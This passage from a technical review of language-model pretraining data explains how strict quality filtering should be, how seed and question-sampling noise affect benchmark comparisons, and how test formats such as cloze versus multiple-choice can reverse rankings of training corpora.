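| Average of nine tests | 39.0% | 39.5% |

Random selection averaged 32.3%, so most of the gain came from the selection method. Switching to the benchmark questions added only half a point, which could be due to chance. The regression had predicted an improvement on all five targets, but the HellaSwag score fell slightly. The effect is much smaller than in BETR's single-test experiments, perhaps because Liu, Zhou and colleagues could only adjust topics and general quality scores, not select individual pages for their resemblance to a question. OpenHermes also consists largely of questions and answers, so the two targets were already fairly similar.

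### How strictly to filter

A stricter filter brings the training text closer to the target but makes it less varied. In *An Empirical Exploration in Quality Filtering of Text Data*, Gao (2021) trained 1.3-billion-parameter models on 40-gigabyte selections from Common Crawl, using filters that discarded between 41% and 93% of documents. As the filter became stricter, average accuracy on 13 tests rose and then fell, even though the amount of training text stayed the same.

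Gao had also invoked Goodhart's law, but for a different measure, the classifier's score as a substitute for the quality of a page. The classifier had been trained to give higher scores to pages like those linked from Reddit. Once it discarded more than about 60% of documents, the share of book-like text fell sharply. Accuracy on LAMBADA, whose passages come from novels, dropped when the classifier discarded somewhat more.

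Mizrahi and colleagues found that the best setting also depends on scale. They compared keeping the top 3%, 10%, 30% and 100% of Nemotron-CC, with the ten tests as the target. For training runs of a given cost $C$, measured in arithmetic operations and divided efficiently between model size and training length, the best percentage to keep was roughly

$$F(C)=4\times10^{-5}\,C^{0.25}$$

The formula gives about 4% at $10^{20}$ operations, 13% at $10^{22}$ and 22% at $10^{23}$. The best of the four settings tested rises from 3% to 10% to 30% over this range. Small models apparently need text close to the target, while larger ones can also learn from noisier and more varied text.

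The trend is less certain at large scale. The models used to fit the curves were trained with at most about $6\times10^{21}$ operations, so the preference for 30% is an extrapolation. On DCLM-RefinedWeb, the exponent was 0.14 instead of 0.25, and the predicted best share at $10^{23}$ operations was only 10%. Extended much further, the two formulas give a best share of 100% at about $4\times10^{25}$ and $10^{30}$ operations, so they are of little use for predicting when filtering will stop helping. Model size seems to matter more than training length. With the size fixed at 6.6 billion parameters, longer training raised the best share from 3% to 10%, but not to 30% at any budget below $10^{24}$ operations.

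Nait Saada and colleagues dispute the trend. They varied the strictness of ordinary quality filters across several model sizes and found no clear pattern once they allowed for noise. They suspect that extrapolation explains the disagreement. But their largest listed run (1.3 billion parameters, 120 billion tokens) used about $9\times10^{20}$ operations, and Mizrahi and colleagues found 3% best throughout that range. The two sets of experiments therefore overlap mainly at amounts of computation where neither would show much change.

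Scarce data are a separate reason to filter less. In *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto (2026) trained models repeatedly on a random sample of 670 million tokens from Common Crawl, with and without five filters. Models with at least 330 million parameters eventually did best on the unfiltered sample, but a 15-million-parameter model showed no sign of doing so. The strictest filter, DCLM-Baseline's, left only 2.1% of the sample, so training had to repeat that text many times. Unfiltered text still produced better models when the team gave that filter's corpus about seven times as many tokens.

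Most of these results are losses on three collections of text. Scores on PIQA, ARC Easy and SocialIQA were much noisier but followed roughly the same trend. Mohri and colleagues estimate that a model would need about $10^{30}$ operations before DCLM's full unfiltered pool of 240 trillion tokens became more useful than the lightly filtered RefinedWeb version. They put the largest pretraining runs at around $5\times10^{26}$ operations, about two thousand times less, and expect filtering to remain important wherever computation is limited.

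## Repeated runs: telling a data effect from chance

Some of the score differences between corpora in these experiments, such as those between FineWeb's processing rules, are small enough to be due to chance. Before crediting a data recipe with a gain, a developer needs to know how much scores vary between runs that use the same recipe.

### Sources of variation

Training starts from random weights and uses the documents in a random order. A number called a seed determines each random choice, so a new seed gives a different model from the same recipe. Scores also go up and down between checkpoints, the copies of the weights that developers save during training, so the result depends a little on where training stops. A benchmark also contains a finite set of questions, and another equally good set would give a different score.

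Training on a random part of a corpus adds another source of chance variation, which is the choice of documents. In *The Lexical Imprint of Pre-training Data*, 3.33-billion-parameter models trained on three random selections of documents from FineWeb-Edu had average scores with a standard deviation of 0.45 points, compared with only 0.09 for three training seeds on a single selection. At 1.34 billion parameters, the standard deviation was smaller across selections (0.26) than across seeds (0.41). Three runs are too few for a precise estimate. Even if scores are normally distributed, the true standard deviation could plausibly be anywhere from half to six times the estimate.

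### The finite set of questions

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats a benchmark's questions as a random sample from a much larger set that its makers could have written. If a model answers a share $p$ of $n$ questions correctly, the standard error of its score is $\sqrt{p(1-p)/n}$. ARC Challenge has 1,172 questions, so for a model that gets half of them right,

$$\text{SE}=\sqrt{\frac{0.5\times0.5}{1172}}\approx 0.0146$$

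or about 1.5 points, and a 95% interval extends 2.9 points either side of the score. If two such models answered separate sets of questions, the standard error of the difference would be $\sqrt2$ times as large, about 2.1 points.

Developers nearly always give both models the same questions, which usually reduces the error. Some questions are easy or hard for both models, and these don't affect the difference in their scores. In an invented example, model A alone answers 130 questions correctly, model B alone answers 110, and both get the same result on the other 932. Model A leads by 20 questions, or 1.7 points. Only the 240 questions on which they differ contribute to the error, which is about $\sqrt{240}/1172$, or 1.3 points. The 95% interval for the lead runs from −0.9 to 4.3 points, so the comparison doesn't show that A is better, even with the smaller error.

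Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, compared more than 100,000 pairs of models. On many benchmarks, the standard error of the difference between two models' scores on the same questions was about the same as the standard error of one model's score. Two models scoring near 50% would therefore need to differ by about 2.9 points on ARC Challenge, or about 8 points on HumanEval, which has 164 problems, to pass the usual 5% significance test.

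The formula assumes that questions are independent, but reading tests often include several questions about the same passage. Miller found that accounting for this tripled the standard error on one such test.

### Repeating the training

*Quantifying Variance in Evaluation Benchmarks* (Madaan, Singh and colleagues, 2024) is an early reference for how much pretraining seeds affect benchmark scores. The team trained ten seven-billion-parameter models on the same 210 billion tokens in the same order, changing only the initial weights. The table gives their results, with the seed variation and the sampling margin averaged over 21 checkpoints.

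| Test | Mean final score | Standard deviation between seeds | 95% margin from the finite questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag | 70.1% | 0.21 | ±0.93 |
| MMLU, cloze form | 37.5% | 0.22 | ±0.79 |
| MMLU, multiple-choice form | 25.9% | 0.57 | ±0.72 |
| PIQA | 76.9% | 0.41 | ±1.99 |
| GSM8K | 4.1% | 0.41 | ±0.87 |
| ARC Challenge | 39.7% | 0.80 | ±2.74 |
| HumanEval | 11.9% | 1.11 | ±3.98 |

A 95% margin is about twice a standard error, so the last column exaggerates the contrast. For ARC Challenge, the comparable figures are 0.80 for seeds and 1.4 for questions. But in *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026), a fine-tuning study, variation between training runs was about twice the sampling error.

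Madaan and colleagues recommend cloze form for comparing pretraining choices, because multiple-choice scores on MMLU varied more between seeds without showing any progress.

They also tested a shortcut that replaces each benchmark with 100 representative questions. On HellaSwag, the standard deviation between seeds rose from 0.21 to 2.06 points. The full test has 100 times as many questions, so if a new seed changed individual answers independently, the shortcut would increase the standard deviation tenfold, which is almost exactly the increase they found. By the same reasoning, a test of 1,000 HellaSwag questions should have about three times the seed variation of the full test.

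*PolyPythias* (Van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) compared ten seeds at each of five model sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters. Accuracy was mostly consistent across seeds, but models trained with different seeds agreed only moderately on individual answers, with a Cohen's kappa of about 0.5, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. Two of the 410-million-parameter runs were clear outliers, and both had sudden spikes in their training loss. A developer who trained only one model per corpus could easily mistake such an outlier for the effect of bad data.

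Chance also affects the scores of larger models. *Physics of Language Models* (2025) describes a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained on 100 billion tokens with eight different seeds. Benchmark accuracy varied greatly between seeds, even when the data order stayed fixed, though HellaSwag accuracy was relatively stable.

Madaan and colleagues and Wang disagree about which kind of variation matters for comparing corpora. Madaan and colleagues consider the variation between seeds closer to what a developer needs, and since it is usually smaller, it allows finer distinctions. Wang objects that no number of repeated runs on the same questions can reveal the error from the choice of questions. Varying the seed is enough to show that a corpus raises the ARC Challenge score, but to show that the corpus makes models better at school science, a developer also has to account for the error from the choice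 of questions.

### Signal and noise

Training every model ten times is too expensive for most developers. In *Signal and Noise*, Heineman, Hofmann and colleagues (2025) looked for a cheaper way to tell which benchmarks rank models reliably. They assembled scores for 465 models on 30 benchmarks of knowledge, mathematics and code. The models range from 60 million to 32 billion parameters and include the DataDecide models, 73 published base models, and the last 30 checkpoints of four large training runs.

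Heineman and colleagues also trained 20 one-billion-parameter models, ten with different initial weights and ten with different data orders. Benchmarks that varied more between these runs also varied more between the last checkpoints of a single run, with an $R^2$ of 0.82 for initial weights and 0.86 for data order. Because of this correlation, and because it requires no extra training, they use variation between checkpoints as their measure of noise. On ARC Challenge, the last 30 checkpoints of a one-billion-parameter model covered a range of 1.7 points. The correlation shows which benchmarks are noisier, but it doesn't show that scores vary as much between checkpoints as between runs, so judging a particular score gap still requires repeated runs.

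If $c_1,\dots,c_n$ are the scores of a run's last $n$ checkpoints, with mean $\bar c$, and $y_1,\dots,y_J$ are the final scores of models trained on different recipes with similar computation, with mean $\bar y$, then

$$\text{noise}=\frac{1}{\bar c}\sqrt{\frac{1}{n-1}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(c_i-\bar c)^2},\qquad \text{signal}=\frac{\max_{j,k}|y_j-y_k|}{\bar y}$$

and the signal-to-noise ratio is the second divided by the first. Suppose that two benchmarks both have a mean score of 50% and a standard deviation of 0.5 points between checkpoints. On one, the best and worst recipes are 8 points apart, so the signal is 0.16, the noise is 0.01 and the ratio is 16. On the other, they are 1.5 points apart and the ratio is 3.

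With this much noise in each score, a recipe must be truly better than another by at least 1.2 points to score higher 95% of the time. On the second benchmark, 1.2 points is most of the gap between the best and worst recipes. Even on the first, 25 evenly spaced recipes would each be only a third of a point from the next, so a single comparison would often put neighbours in the wrong order.

Across the OLMES benchmarks, the signal-to-noise ratio had a correlation of 0.79 with decision accuracy, the share of recipe pairs that small models' scores rank correctly. Neither signal nor noise alone predicted decision accuracy well. For example, MMLU and CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday knowledge, have similar signals of about 0.055, but CommonsenseQA has more than twice the noise. The scores of models with 150 million parameters ranked 89% of pairs correctly on MMLU but 69% on CommonsenseQA.

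Madaan and colleagues had earlier calculated a different ratio, a model's mean score divided by the standard deviation between seeds. That ratio can be high even when models trained on different corpora all get the same score, so it can't be used to identify tests that are useful for choosing data.

### Three ways to reduce the noise

The simplest remedy is to average the scores of the last few checkpoints. Heineman and colleagues averaged five checkpoints for both small and large models, using bits per byte as the metric, and decision accuracy for the 30-task average rose from 68.9% to 71.3%. On most individual tasks, decision accuracy changed by less than a point, and on a few, including PIQA and SocialIQA, it fell slightly. Averaging also helped to predict the final ranking from unfinished runs, which can help a developer stop weak candidates early. It does not correct for an unlucky seed,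 because the seed affects every checkpoint in the run.

Another option is to drop noisy subtasks. Heineman and colleagues ranked MMLU's 57 subjects by signal-to-noise ratio and kept the best 16, which raised decision accuracy by 2.6 points. Keeping six subtasks of AutoBencher, a large set of questions that a language model wrote from Wikipedia articles, raised decision accuracy by 5 points. However, Heineman and colleagues used the same 25 recipes to choose the subtasks and to measure the gain, so the benefit may be smaller for new recipes. Dropping subjects also makes the test cover less knowledge.

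They suggest that noisy subjects may contain bad questions. Of the 20 MMLU subjects with errors in at least 5% of their questions, ten are among the 20 with the lowest ratios. About seven would be expected by chance, so this is weak evidence.

Replacing accuracy with bits per byte produced the largest improvements. The table lists signal-to-noise ratios for one-billion-parameter models and decision accuracy for 150-million-parameter models.

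| Test | Ratio, usual score | Ratio, bits per byte | Decision accuracy, usual score | Decision accuracy, bits per byte |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC Challenge | 6.6 | 44.8 | 83.3% | 95.0% |
| HellaSwag | 11.8 | 14.9 | 74.3% | 95.3% |
| MMLU | 9.8 | 35.9 | 89.0% | 92.0% |
| PIQA | 4.2 | 8.8 | 73.3% | 72.7% |
| GSM8K | 1.2 | 7.0 | 46.0% | 76.7% |
| MATH | 1.9 | 88.6 | 51.0% | 90.0% |
| BBH | 3.6 | 2.5 | 64.7% | 55.0% |

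Decision accuracy improved on 90% of the benchmarks, with BBH an exception. The mathematics tests, which had been useless, became informative. Using bits per byte also changes the target, because the large models are now ranked by it too, so the doubt about solved problems in DataDecide applies here.

### A reliable difference can still be the wrong one

A wide spread shows that scores on a test differ between corpora, but not that the corpora differ in the quality the developer cares about. In the benchmark-targeting experiments, for example, TriviaQA had a very large signal, but much of it came from which test the training text resembled. Decision accuracy has the same weakness, because small and large models can both benefit from text that resembles the test.

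In *How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?*, Niklaus, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026) trained models of four sizes on two corpora. One contained only highly rated FineWeb pages. In the other, half of the tokens came from pages that a small language model had rewritten as tables, each followed by a question and answer. For each corpus and model size, they ran every combination of three seeds for the initial weights and three for the data order, for a total of 72 runs of 21 billion tokens each. Scores are averages over 12 tests, with the standard deviation across each set of nine runs.

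| Model size | Web pages only | Half rewritten as tables | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 9.59 ± 0.44 | 14.30 ± 0.20 | 4.71 |
| 1.7 billion | 12.09 ± 0.27 | 17.25 ± 0.16 | 5.16 |
| 2.9 billion | 12.67 ± 0.22 | 17.89 ± 0.19 | 5.22 |
| 6.2 billion | 13.38 ± 0.49 | 18.61 ± 0.20 | 5.23 |

Every gain is more than ten times the larger of the two standard deviations, so chance can't explain it. It is less clear whether the data are better in general. In a related comparison with the DCLM corpus, the table format raised the score on SQuAD, a reading test, by 18.7 points but lowered the HellaSwag score from 9.3 to 7.7. Niklaus and colleagues distinguish general data quality from a match with the format of the benchmarks, and running more seeds would not show which one caused the gains.

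The grid also helps check the study's other results, most of which come from single runs. With a standard deviation of 0.2 points per run, two runs on equally good data would often differ by 0.3 points and occasionally by more than 0.5. The best format for rewriting pages led the best earlier one by 0.73 points, which probably reflects a real difference, but the second-best format's lead of 0.25 could be chance. Some single-run results look noisier than those in the grid. A 2.9-billion-parameter model scored 14.8 when trained on text rewritten by a 4-billion-parameter generator, compared with 16.0 for a smaller generator and 16.4 for a larger one. The grid varied the seeds for training but not for rewriting, so it doesn't measure chance variation in the generated text.

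### Choosing the best of many mixtures

A developer who tries many data mixtures and reports the highest score will usually overstate how good the winner is, an error statisticians call the winner's curse. Each score is the mixture's true score plus some luck, and the top-scoring mixture is likely to have had good luck as well as a high true score.

*The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026) gives a formula for the overstatement that also applies here. If $\tau$ is the standard deviation of the true scores and $\sigma$ that of the noise, and both follow normal distributions, the best of $K$ candidates overstates its true score on average by

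$$\frac{\sigma^2}{\sqrt{\tau^2+\sigma^2}}\;\kappa_K$$

where $\kappa_K$ is the expected maximum of $K$ draws from a standard normal distribution, about 1.5 for 10 candidates and 2.3 for 64. Suppose that a developer tests 64 mixtures with noise of 0.5 points. If the true scores have a standard deviation of 1 point, the winner appears to be 2.6 points above the average mixture and is really 2.1 above it. If the mixtures are more alike, with a standard deviation of 0.3, the winner appears to be 1.4 points above average but is really only 0.4 above. The inflation is worst when a developer is choosing between many similar candidates, as in the final stages of tuning a mixture.

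RegMix's mixture beat the best of 64 random ones even though the random winner had the advantage of selection, so the result for RegMix is somewhat stronger than it looks. The gap of almost ten points on HumanEval across five midtraining mixtures looks weaker, because by Wang's rule of thumb, five equally good models would typically cover a range of about 6 points on a test this small.

In *SOTA or Luck?*, Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026) measured the same effect on 14 public leaderboards of finished models, where the luck comes from the choice of questions. They estimate that the top scores are between 0.09 and 3.86 points too high. To check their method, they split each test in half at random, picked the winner on one half and rescored it on the other. The average error in the winning score was 2.38 points, and their correction reduced it to 0.73.

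Testing all candidates on the same questions helps here too. As *Sharp Bounds on the Winner's Bias under Independent and Nonnegatively Correlated Noise* (2026) explains, the winner depends on the differences between candidates' scores, and errors that the candidates share cancel out of those differences.

### What a sound comparison reports

A sound report of a data effect gives the number of seeds and what they varied, an interval for the difference between the corpora, and the number of candidates the developer tried. *ReScraper* (2026), which compares two ways of cleaning web pages, comes close to this standard. Its main results use one run per corpus and show a gap of 1.4 points between the 400-million-parameter models. Five seeds per corpus then gave averages of 15.4 and 14.2, with standard deviations of about 0.4, and the worst run on the better corpus beat the best run on the other.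 These figures imply a 95% interval of roughly 0.7 to 1.8 points for the gain. The interval covers only chance variation in training, and only at the smallest model size.

Developers who can't repeat every run can repeat the comparison that matters most. *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (2026) tests whether a short first stage on artificial symbol sequences helps later training. The three-billion-parameter runs alone used over a trillion tokens, so most configurations were run only once. The researchers repeated the most important one with new seeds and, for each seed, compared models with and without the first stage. Word-for-word recall of text improved in only two of three seeds, and they based their conclusion about recall on a wider set of runs instead.

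The mixture that wins a large search also needs to be retested on new questions, because its score may partly reflect luck with the original ones. The model may also have come from a lucky training run, so the developer should retrain the winning mixture and its closest rival with new seeds. This takes a few extra runs, however many mixtures were in the search.

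## The same models tested in different ways

The way a developer puts questions to models can reverse a comparison between training corpora, even when the models themselves don't change. For example, Qian and colleagues at the University of Oslo scored six Norwegian models on the same multiple-choice tasks in two ways, both with five solved examples in the prompt. The models have two billion parameters each and differ only in their training text.

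| | Setup A | Setup B |
|---|---|---|
| Form | Cloze | Multiple-choice |
| Measure | Accuracy | Probability of the correct answer |
| Correction for answer length | None | Per character |
| Scale for each task | Chance is 0, a perfect score is 1 | Standard deviations from the task's mean score |
| Average taken over | Categories of task | Individual tasks |
| Highest-ranked corpus | MADLAD-400, a web corpus | A corpus translated from English by software |
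| Lowest-ranked corpus | A corpus translated from English by software | MADLAD-400 |

Kendall's tau between the two rankings is −0.6, so they order only 3 of the 15 pairs of corpora the same way. A developer choosing a corpus for the next model would have picked MADLAD-400 under setup A but ruled it out first under setup B.

Both setups have weaknesses that may explain part of the reversal. Setup A doesn't correct for length, so it favours short answers. Setup B measures the probability of the correct letter, which depends on more than the ability to answer. If two models are both guessing, one that spreads all its probability evenly over the letters A to D gets 25%, while one that gives half its probability to continuations that aren't letters and splits the rest evenly gets 12.5%. Setup B also rescales every task to the same spread, so a task on which all the models guess affects the ranking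 as much as one with real differences. The reversal shows that two setups can rank the same models differently, but not how often well-chosen setups do.

### Three criteria for a good setup

Qian and colleagues wanted a way to choose between setups without knowing which corpus is best. They tested 11 checkpoints from each of 26 existing two-billion-parameter models on 80 tasks. Each model had been trained on 100 billion tokens of Norwegian, Finnish, French or Spanish. They varied eight choices: the number of solved examples, the number of prompt wordings, the form of the question, the correction for answer length, the measure, the scale, the method of averaging, and, for tasks with written answers, whether the model always writes its most probable next token or samples at random. This gave 1,488 setups for the multiple-choice tasks alone.

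They judged each setup by three criteria:

- **Monotonicity** is high if scores rise steadily during training. It is the Spearman rank correlation between the number of training tokens and the score, averaged over models. A value of 1 means that the score rose at every checkpoint.
- **Non-randomness** is the distance of the best final score from chance, relative to noise.
- **Ranking consistency** is high if the order of the models stays the same from one checkpoint to the next. It is the average Kendall's tau between neighbouring checkpoints in the second half of training.

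If $s_{\max}$ is the best model's final score, $b$ is the score from guessing and $\hat\sigma$ is the standard deviation over the last five checkpoints, averaged over models, then

$$\text{non-randomness}=\frac{s_{\max}-b}{\hat\sigma}$$

In an invented example, a best score of 34% on a four-option test with noise of 0.6 points gives (34 − 25)/0.6, or 15.

Developers had used these criteria to choose which tests to include, as in *FineWeb2* (2025), which describes a multilingual web corpus. Qian and colleagues used them to decide how to run the tests.

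### Which choices helped

To isolate the effect of each choice, the team compared pairs of setups that differed only in that choice. An option's win rate is the share of these comparisons in which it did better, averaged over the three criteria. The team then repeated the analysis on the larger models Olmo 3 7B, Apertus 8B and Prelude 9B.

| Option | Win rate, 2 billion parameters | Win rate, 7 to 9 billion |
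|---|---|---|
| Answer probability | 93% | 63% |
| Accuracy | 6% | 37% |
| Cloze form | 76% | 61% |
| Multiple-choice form | 20% | 38% |
| A single prompt wording | 37% | 35% |

Prompts with five solved examples worked better than prompts with none at both model sizes and in all four languages. For the small models, five examples did better in 70% of comparisons, and the advantage was clearest in monotonicity. Using several prompt wordings also worked better than using one at both sizes.

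Accuracy and the multiple-choice form improved most with model size. Accuracy won 9% of comparisons on monotonicity for the small models and 53% for the larger ones. The multiple-choice form rose from 33% to 71% on ranking consistency. For the larger models in Norwegian, the best choice was a hybrid form that lists the options without letters and scores the full text of each.

The evidence on larger models is thin because there are only three of them, they differ in architecture and training length as well as data, and the comparison of forms covers only Finnish and Norwegian. Qian and colleagues treat the changes with size as suggestive. But DataDecide had found a similar pattern in English, with raw answer probabilities most useful for the smallest models and accuracy catching up as models grew.

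The remaining choices mattered less or depended on the others. Dividing by the number of characters was slightly better than the alternatives for small models. Averaging over tasks rather than categories made little difference, and no scale was best everywhere. A developer could settle most of these choices one at a time, since the setup that combined the best option for each ranked sixth among the 264 setups available in every language.

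Testing a model with several prompt wordings is also safer than searching for the single best one. *On the Stability of Prompt Ranking in Large Language Model Evaluation* (2026) compared prompts on different random samples of test questions. With 50 GSM8K questions, the prompt that most often came first did so only about 40% of the time. Rankings were more stable with 200 questions but still far from perfectly stable, and even a fairly stable overall ranking didn't guarantee that the same prompt would come first each time.

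### When a setup is stable but wrong

None of the three criteria checks whether a setup ranks the corpora correctly. A test that measured only how familiar a model was with the layout of quiz questions could do very well on all three. Scores would rise steadily during training, end far from their starting point and rank the models in a stable order, with the model trained on the corpus containing the most quizzes in first place. Qian and colleagues acknowledge that a setup can satisfy the criteria while measuring a narrow ability or missing differences in data that matter later.

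A setup can also score better on a criterion without becoming more informative. A developer who tests several prompt wordings can report either the mean score or the highest. Reporting the highest gave better non-randomness in 80% of comparisons, partly because the highest of several scores tends to be above chance even if the model is guessing. If a model guesses on 1,000 four-option questions, its score has a standard error of about 1.4 points. The highest of five independent scores would average about 26.6%, but non-randomness is still measured against 25%. In the actual results, the highest accuracy was 3.0 points above the mean after 2 billion training tokens and 5.3 points above it at the end of training. The mean did slightly better on the other two criteria.

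Answer probability has a similar advantage built in. Its chance level is set at zero, so any probability at all counts as distance from chance. After division by length, the measure for a correct answer $a^*$ with $|a^*|$ characters is

$$\exp\!\left(\frac{\ell(a^*\mid x)}{|a^*|}\right)$$

In the earlier puddle example, "water vapour" had a log-likelihood of −9.6 over 12 characters, which gives $e^{-0.8}$, or 0.45. That is far above zero even though the same model gave "ice" a higher raw probability, so the measure's 95% win rate on non-randomness is weak evidence in its favour. Its 92% win rates on the other two criteria are more persuasive, though a continuous measure will give smoother curves than accuracy.

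This measure is also nearly the same as bits per byte. Where every character takes one byte, it equals 2 to the power of minus the bits per byte. Like bits per byte, it therefore doesn't take the wrong answers into account and can favor models that are familiar with a style of text.

A stronger test would be to train larger models on the same corpora and check which setup's ranking of the small models best predicts the ranking of the larger ones. The three larger models can't be used for this because they weren't trained on the corpora that the small models were used to compare. Even then, the larger models' scores might not measure the right ability.

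### Why small models fail in multiple-choice form

A model can favour the right answer in cloze form and still score no better than chance when it must choose among lettered options. Such a model fails to connect the answer to its letter, a skill that *Answer, Assemble, Ace* (2024) calls symbol binding.

Gu and colleagues tested 15 base models in both forms while developing OLMES. These are some of their results, in per cent:

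| Model | ARC Easy, cloze | ARC Easy, multiple-choice | MMLU, cloze | MMLU, multiple-choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Falcon-7B | 80.6 | 25.3 | 42.1 | 28.0 |
| StableLM2-1.6B | 75.3 | 69.6 | 37.1 | 40.4 |
| OLMo-7B | 78.9 | 27.0 | 40.5 | 28.3 |
| OLMo-7B-0424 | 81.5 | 83.6 | 42.4 | 54.4 |
| Llama3-70B | 89.6 | 97.7 | 60.7 | 79.8 |

Falcon-7B gets four-fifths of the ARC Easy questions right in cloze form but is at chance when it has to choose a letter. The much smaller StableLM2-1.6B can use the letters, so size isn't the whole explanation. Training data probably matter too. *Leveraging Large Language Models for Multiple Choice Question Answering* (2022) found large differences in symbol binding between models and suggested that training on code improves it, since code often uses short labels to refer to longer items, as in dictionaries and numbered lists.

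The gap between the two OLMo models depends heavily on the test format. On MMLU, OLMo-7B-0424, a later model of the same size with an improved recipe, leads the original by 26 points in multiple-choice form but only 2 points in cloze form. Neither figure cleanly measures how much more it learned about the exam subjects. The first includes its new ability to use answer letters, and the second may be too low because cloze scores level off in strong models. Llama3-70B, for example, gets 93.7% on ARC Challenge in multiple-choice form but only 69.0% in cloze form.

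When Gu and colleagues followed OLMo-7B-0424 through training, its multiple-choice score on MMLU stayed near chance until about 400 billion tokens and then rose quickly. Most small-scale corpus comparisons stop well before that point. If models learn to answer with letters earlier on one corpus than on another, a comparison made around that point can show a large MMLU gap that mostly disappears with longer training. A developer can check for this by scoring every model in both the multiple-choice and completion forms.

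HellaSwag and WinoGrande are exceptions to the general shift towards multiple-choice form. Even the strongest models in the study did better on them in cloze form, probably because choosing a natural continuation is close to what a base model does in training. On HellaSwag, the gap was only 0.4 points for Llama3-70B, but Mistral-7B scored 83.0% in cloze form and 71.5% in multiple-choice form.

### What OLMES fixes

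Before OLMES, published scores with the same name often came from different tests. Llama 3 8B had a "25-shot ARC Challenge" score of 60.2% on Hugging Face's leaderboard and 78.6% in Meta's documentation, because the leaderboard used cloze form and Meta used multiple-choice form. Its lead over Llama 2 13B was 0.8 points on the leaderboard and 11 points in Meta's figures.

OLMES prevents this by fixing every detail of the prompt. Gu and colleagues chose the solved examples by hand and balanced the letters of their correct answers, so that a prompt doesn't contain, for example, four As and one B. OLMES also puts a space before each letter in the list of options, so that tokenizers use the same token for the letter there and in the answer. For most tests with more than 1,500 questions, it uses a fixed random sample of 1,000.

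Gu and colleagues tested five models on three benchmarks to see whether small departures from the standard changed the scores. They changed the punctuation and the word before the answer, replaced three of the five examples, or did both. The average over all versions was usually within 1 point of the standard score and never more than 1.4 points from it. The choice between cloze and multiple-choice form affects scores far more than these changes do.

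OLMES tests each model in both multiple-choice and cloze form and keeps the better score. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025) does the same for the previous generation of Olmo models. This lets weak and strong models appear in one table, but nearly equal scores can mean different things. On MMLU, StableLM2-1.6B scores 40.4% in multiple-choice form and OLMo-7B scores 40.5% in cloze form. When both models are tested in the same form, OLMo-7B leads by 3.4 points in cloze and trails by 12 in multiple-choice.

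A standard makes scores reproducible, but not necessarily the most useful for choosing data. Qian and colleagues point out that the OLMES settings were chosen by convention and by the accuracy they produced, not by how well they tracked progress or distinguished between models.

### How the Olmo 3 team designed its tests

Ettinger and colleagues built OlmoBaseEval, the 43-task suite for Olmo 3, with an easy suite for small models and a main suite for large ones because no single setup works at every model size.

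The easy suite measures bits per byte on correct answers, including worked solutions to mathematics problems and finished programs. The team tested it on 25 models from an earlier scaling study and saw useful differences even at 190 million parameters. The largest models they trained from scratch for data experiments, with a billion parameters and 100 billion training tokens, were still too weak to show improvement on the main suite. They also checked that models with better bits per byte on the easy suite tended to rank higher on the main one.

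The main suite uses the usual formats for reporting large models' results. The model picks a letter, writes a short answer, works through a mathematics problem or writes code that the software runs. HellaSwag and WinoGrande stay in cloze form. The team removed BoolQ because models tended to switch between favouring "yes" and "no" during training. It also replaced samples of 1,000 questions with full tests where it could.

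The team averaged scores within groups of tests to avoid making decisions from dozens of separate scores. It formed the groups from its collection of published models' scores using Ward's clustering, which starts with each test in its own group and repeatedly merges the two groups whose combination adds least to the variation within groups. The team chose by hand when to stop merging, and it split the multiple-choice questions by subject. The final groups are science and technical multiple-choice questions, other multiple-choice questions, short answers and continuations, mathematics, code, and filling gaps in code.

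These groups partly reflect the form of the test. Short-answer tests moved to a different group when the team converted them to multiple choice, and *A tour of data, eval, and scaling language models with Olmo* (Heineman, 2026) describes the grouping as driven by format. Two tests of the same knowledge can therefore rank models differently because one requires a letter and the other a written answer. Ten multiple-choice tests on ten subjects also provide less evidence than ten independent tests would.

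The four held-out benchmarks are MMLU Pro, a harder version of MMLU; LBPP, a set of programming problems; DeepMind Math; and BBH. They offer some protection against tuning to particular questions but less against tuning to a question format, because all four use formats that also appear in the main suite, and none includes factual or reading questions with short written answers.

### One reading test in two forms

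CoQA, a set of conversational questions about a passage, shows how much the test format alone can change a score. In the original format, the model writes an answer, and the software measures its word overlap with a reference answer. The score, F1, combines the share of the model's words that are in the reference with the share of the reference's words that are in the model's answer. For the multiple-choice version, Ettinger and colleagues kept the original questions and answers and used a language model to write wrong options.

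| Model | Written answer (F1) | Multiple-choice (accuracy) |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | 12.4 | 95.8 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 14.9 | 94.3 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 71.5 | 92.7 |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 40.4 | 96.8 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 73.9 | 95.1 |
| Olmo 3 32B | 74.1 | 96.4 |

Gemma 3 27B, a base model from Google, has one of the lowest scores on CoQA when it writes its answers and a nearly perfect score when it picks them. Some gap is normal, because the two columns use different measures and picking an answer is easier than writing one. But poor reading can't explain a gap of 83 points. The same model scores 92.4 when it writes answers for SQuAD, another reading test, and the smaller Gemma 2 9B doesn't have this problem on CoQA.

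Ettinger and colleagues don't explain Gemma's low score, but extra text after a correct answer could produce one like it. If the reference is a single word and the model writes that word followed by 14 others, the answer contains the whole reference but only one-fifteenth of its words match, so F1 is 12.5%. They introduced the multiple-choice versions because lists of accepted answers are often incomplete, which leads the software to mark correct answers wrong. On the new version, however, all six models in the table score between 92.7% and 96.8%, which makes them hard to tell apart.

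Gemma 3 27B's low CoQA score puts it behind Olmo 3 32B in a ranking by average score. Across the nine short-answer and continuation tests, Olmo 3 32B averages 79.8 and Gemma 3 27B averages 73.5. Without CoQA, Gemma 3 27B leads by 81.2 to 80.5.

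## What the questions measure: studies that alter or inspect them

Even when the format is fixed, a model can score higher because it carries out more steps of inference correctly, stores more of the facts, is more familiar with the test's writing style, or memorized the questions during training. Researchers can tell these explanations apart by altering the questions or searching the training text.

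| Explanation | Prediction |
|---|---|
| Multi-step inference | The score holds on new problems of equal difficulty, whatever the names and numbers |
| Stored knowledge | The score holds when the wording changes, and the facts appear in the training text |
| Familiarity with a style | The model beats chance with the question hidden, or improves on unseen questions from one test but not on other tests of the same skill |
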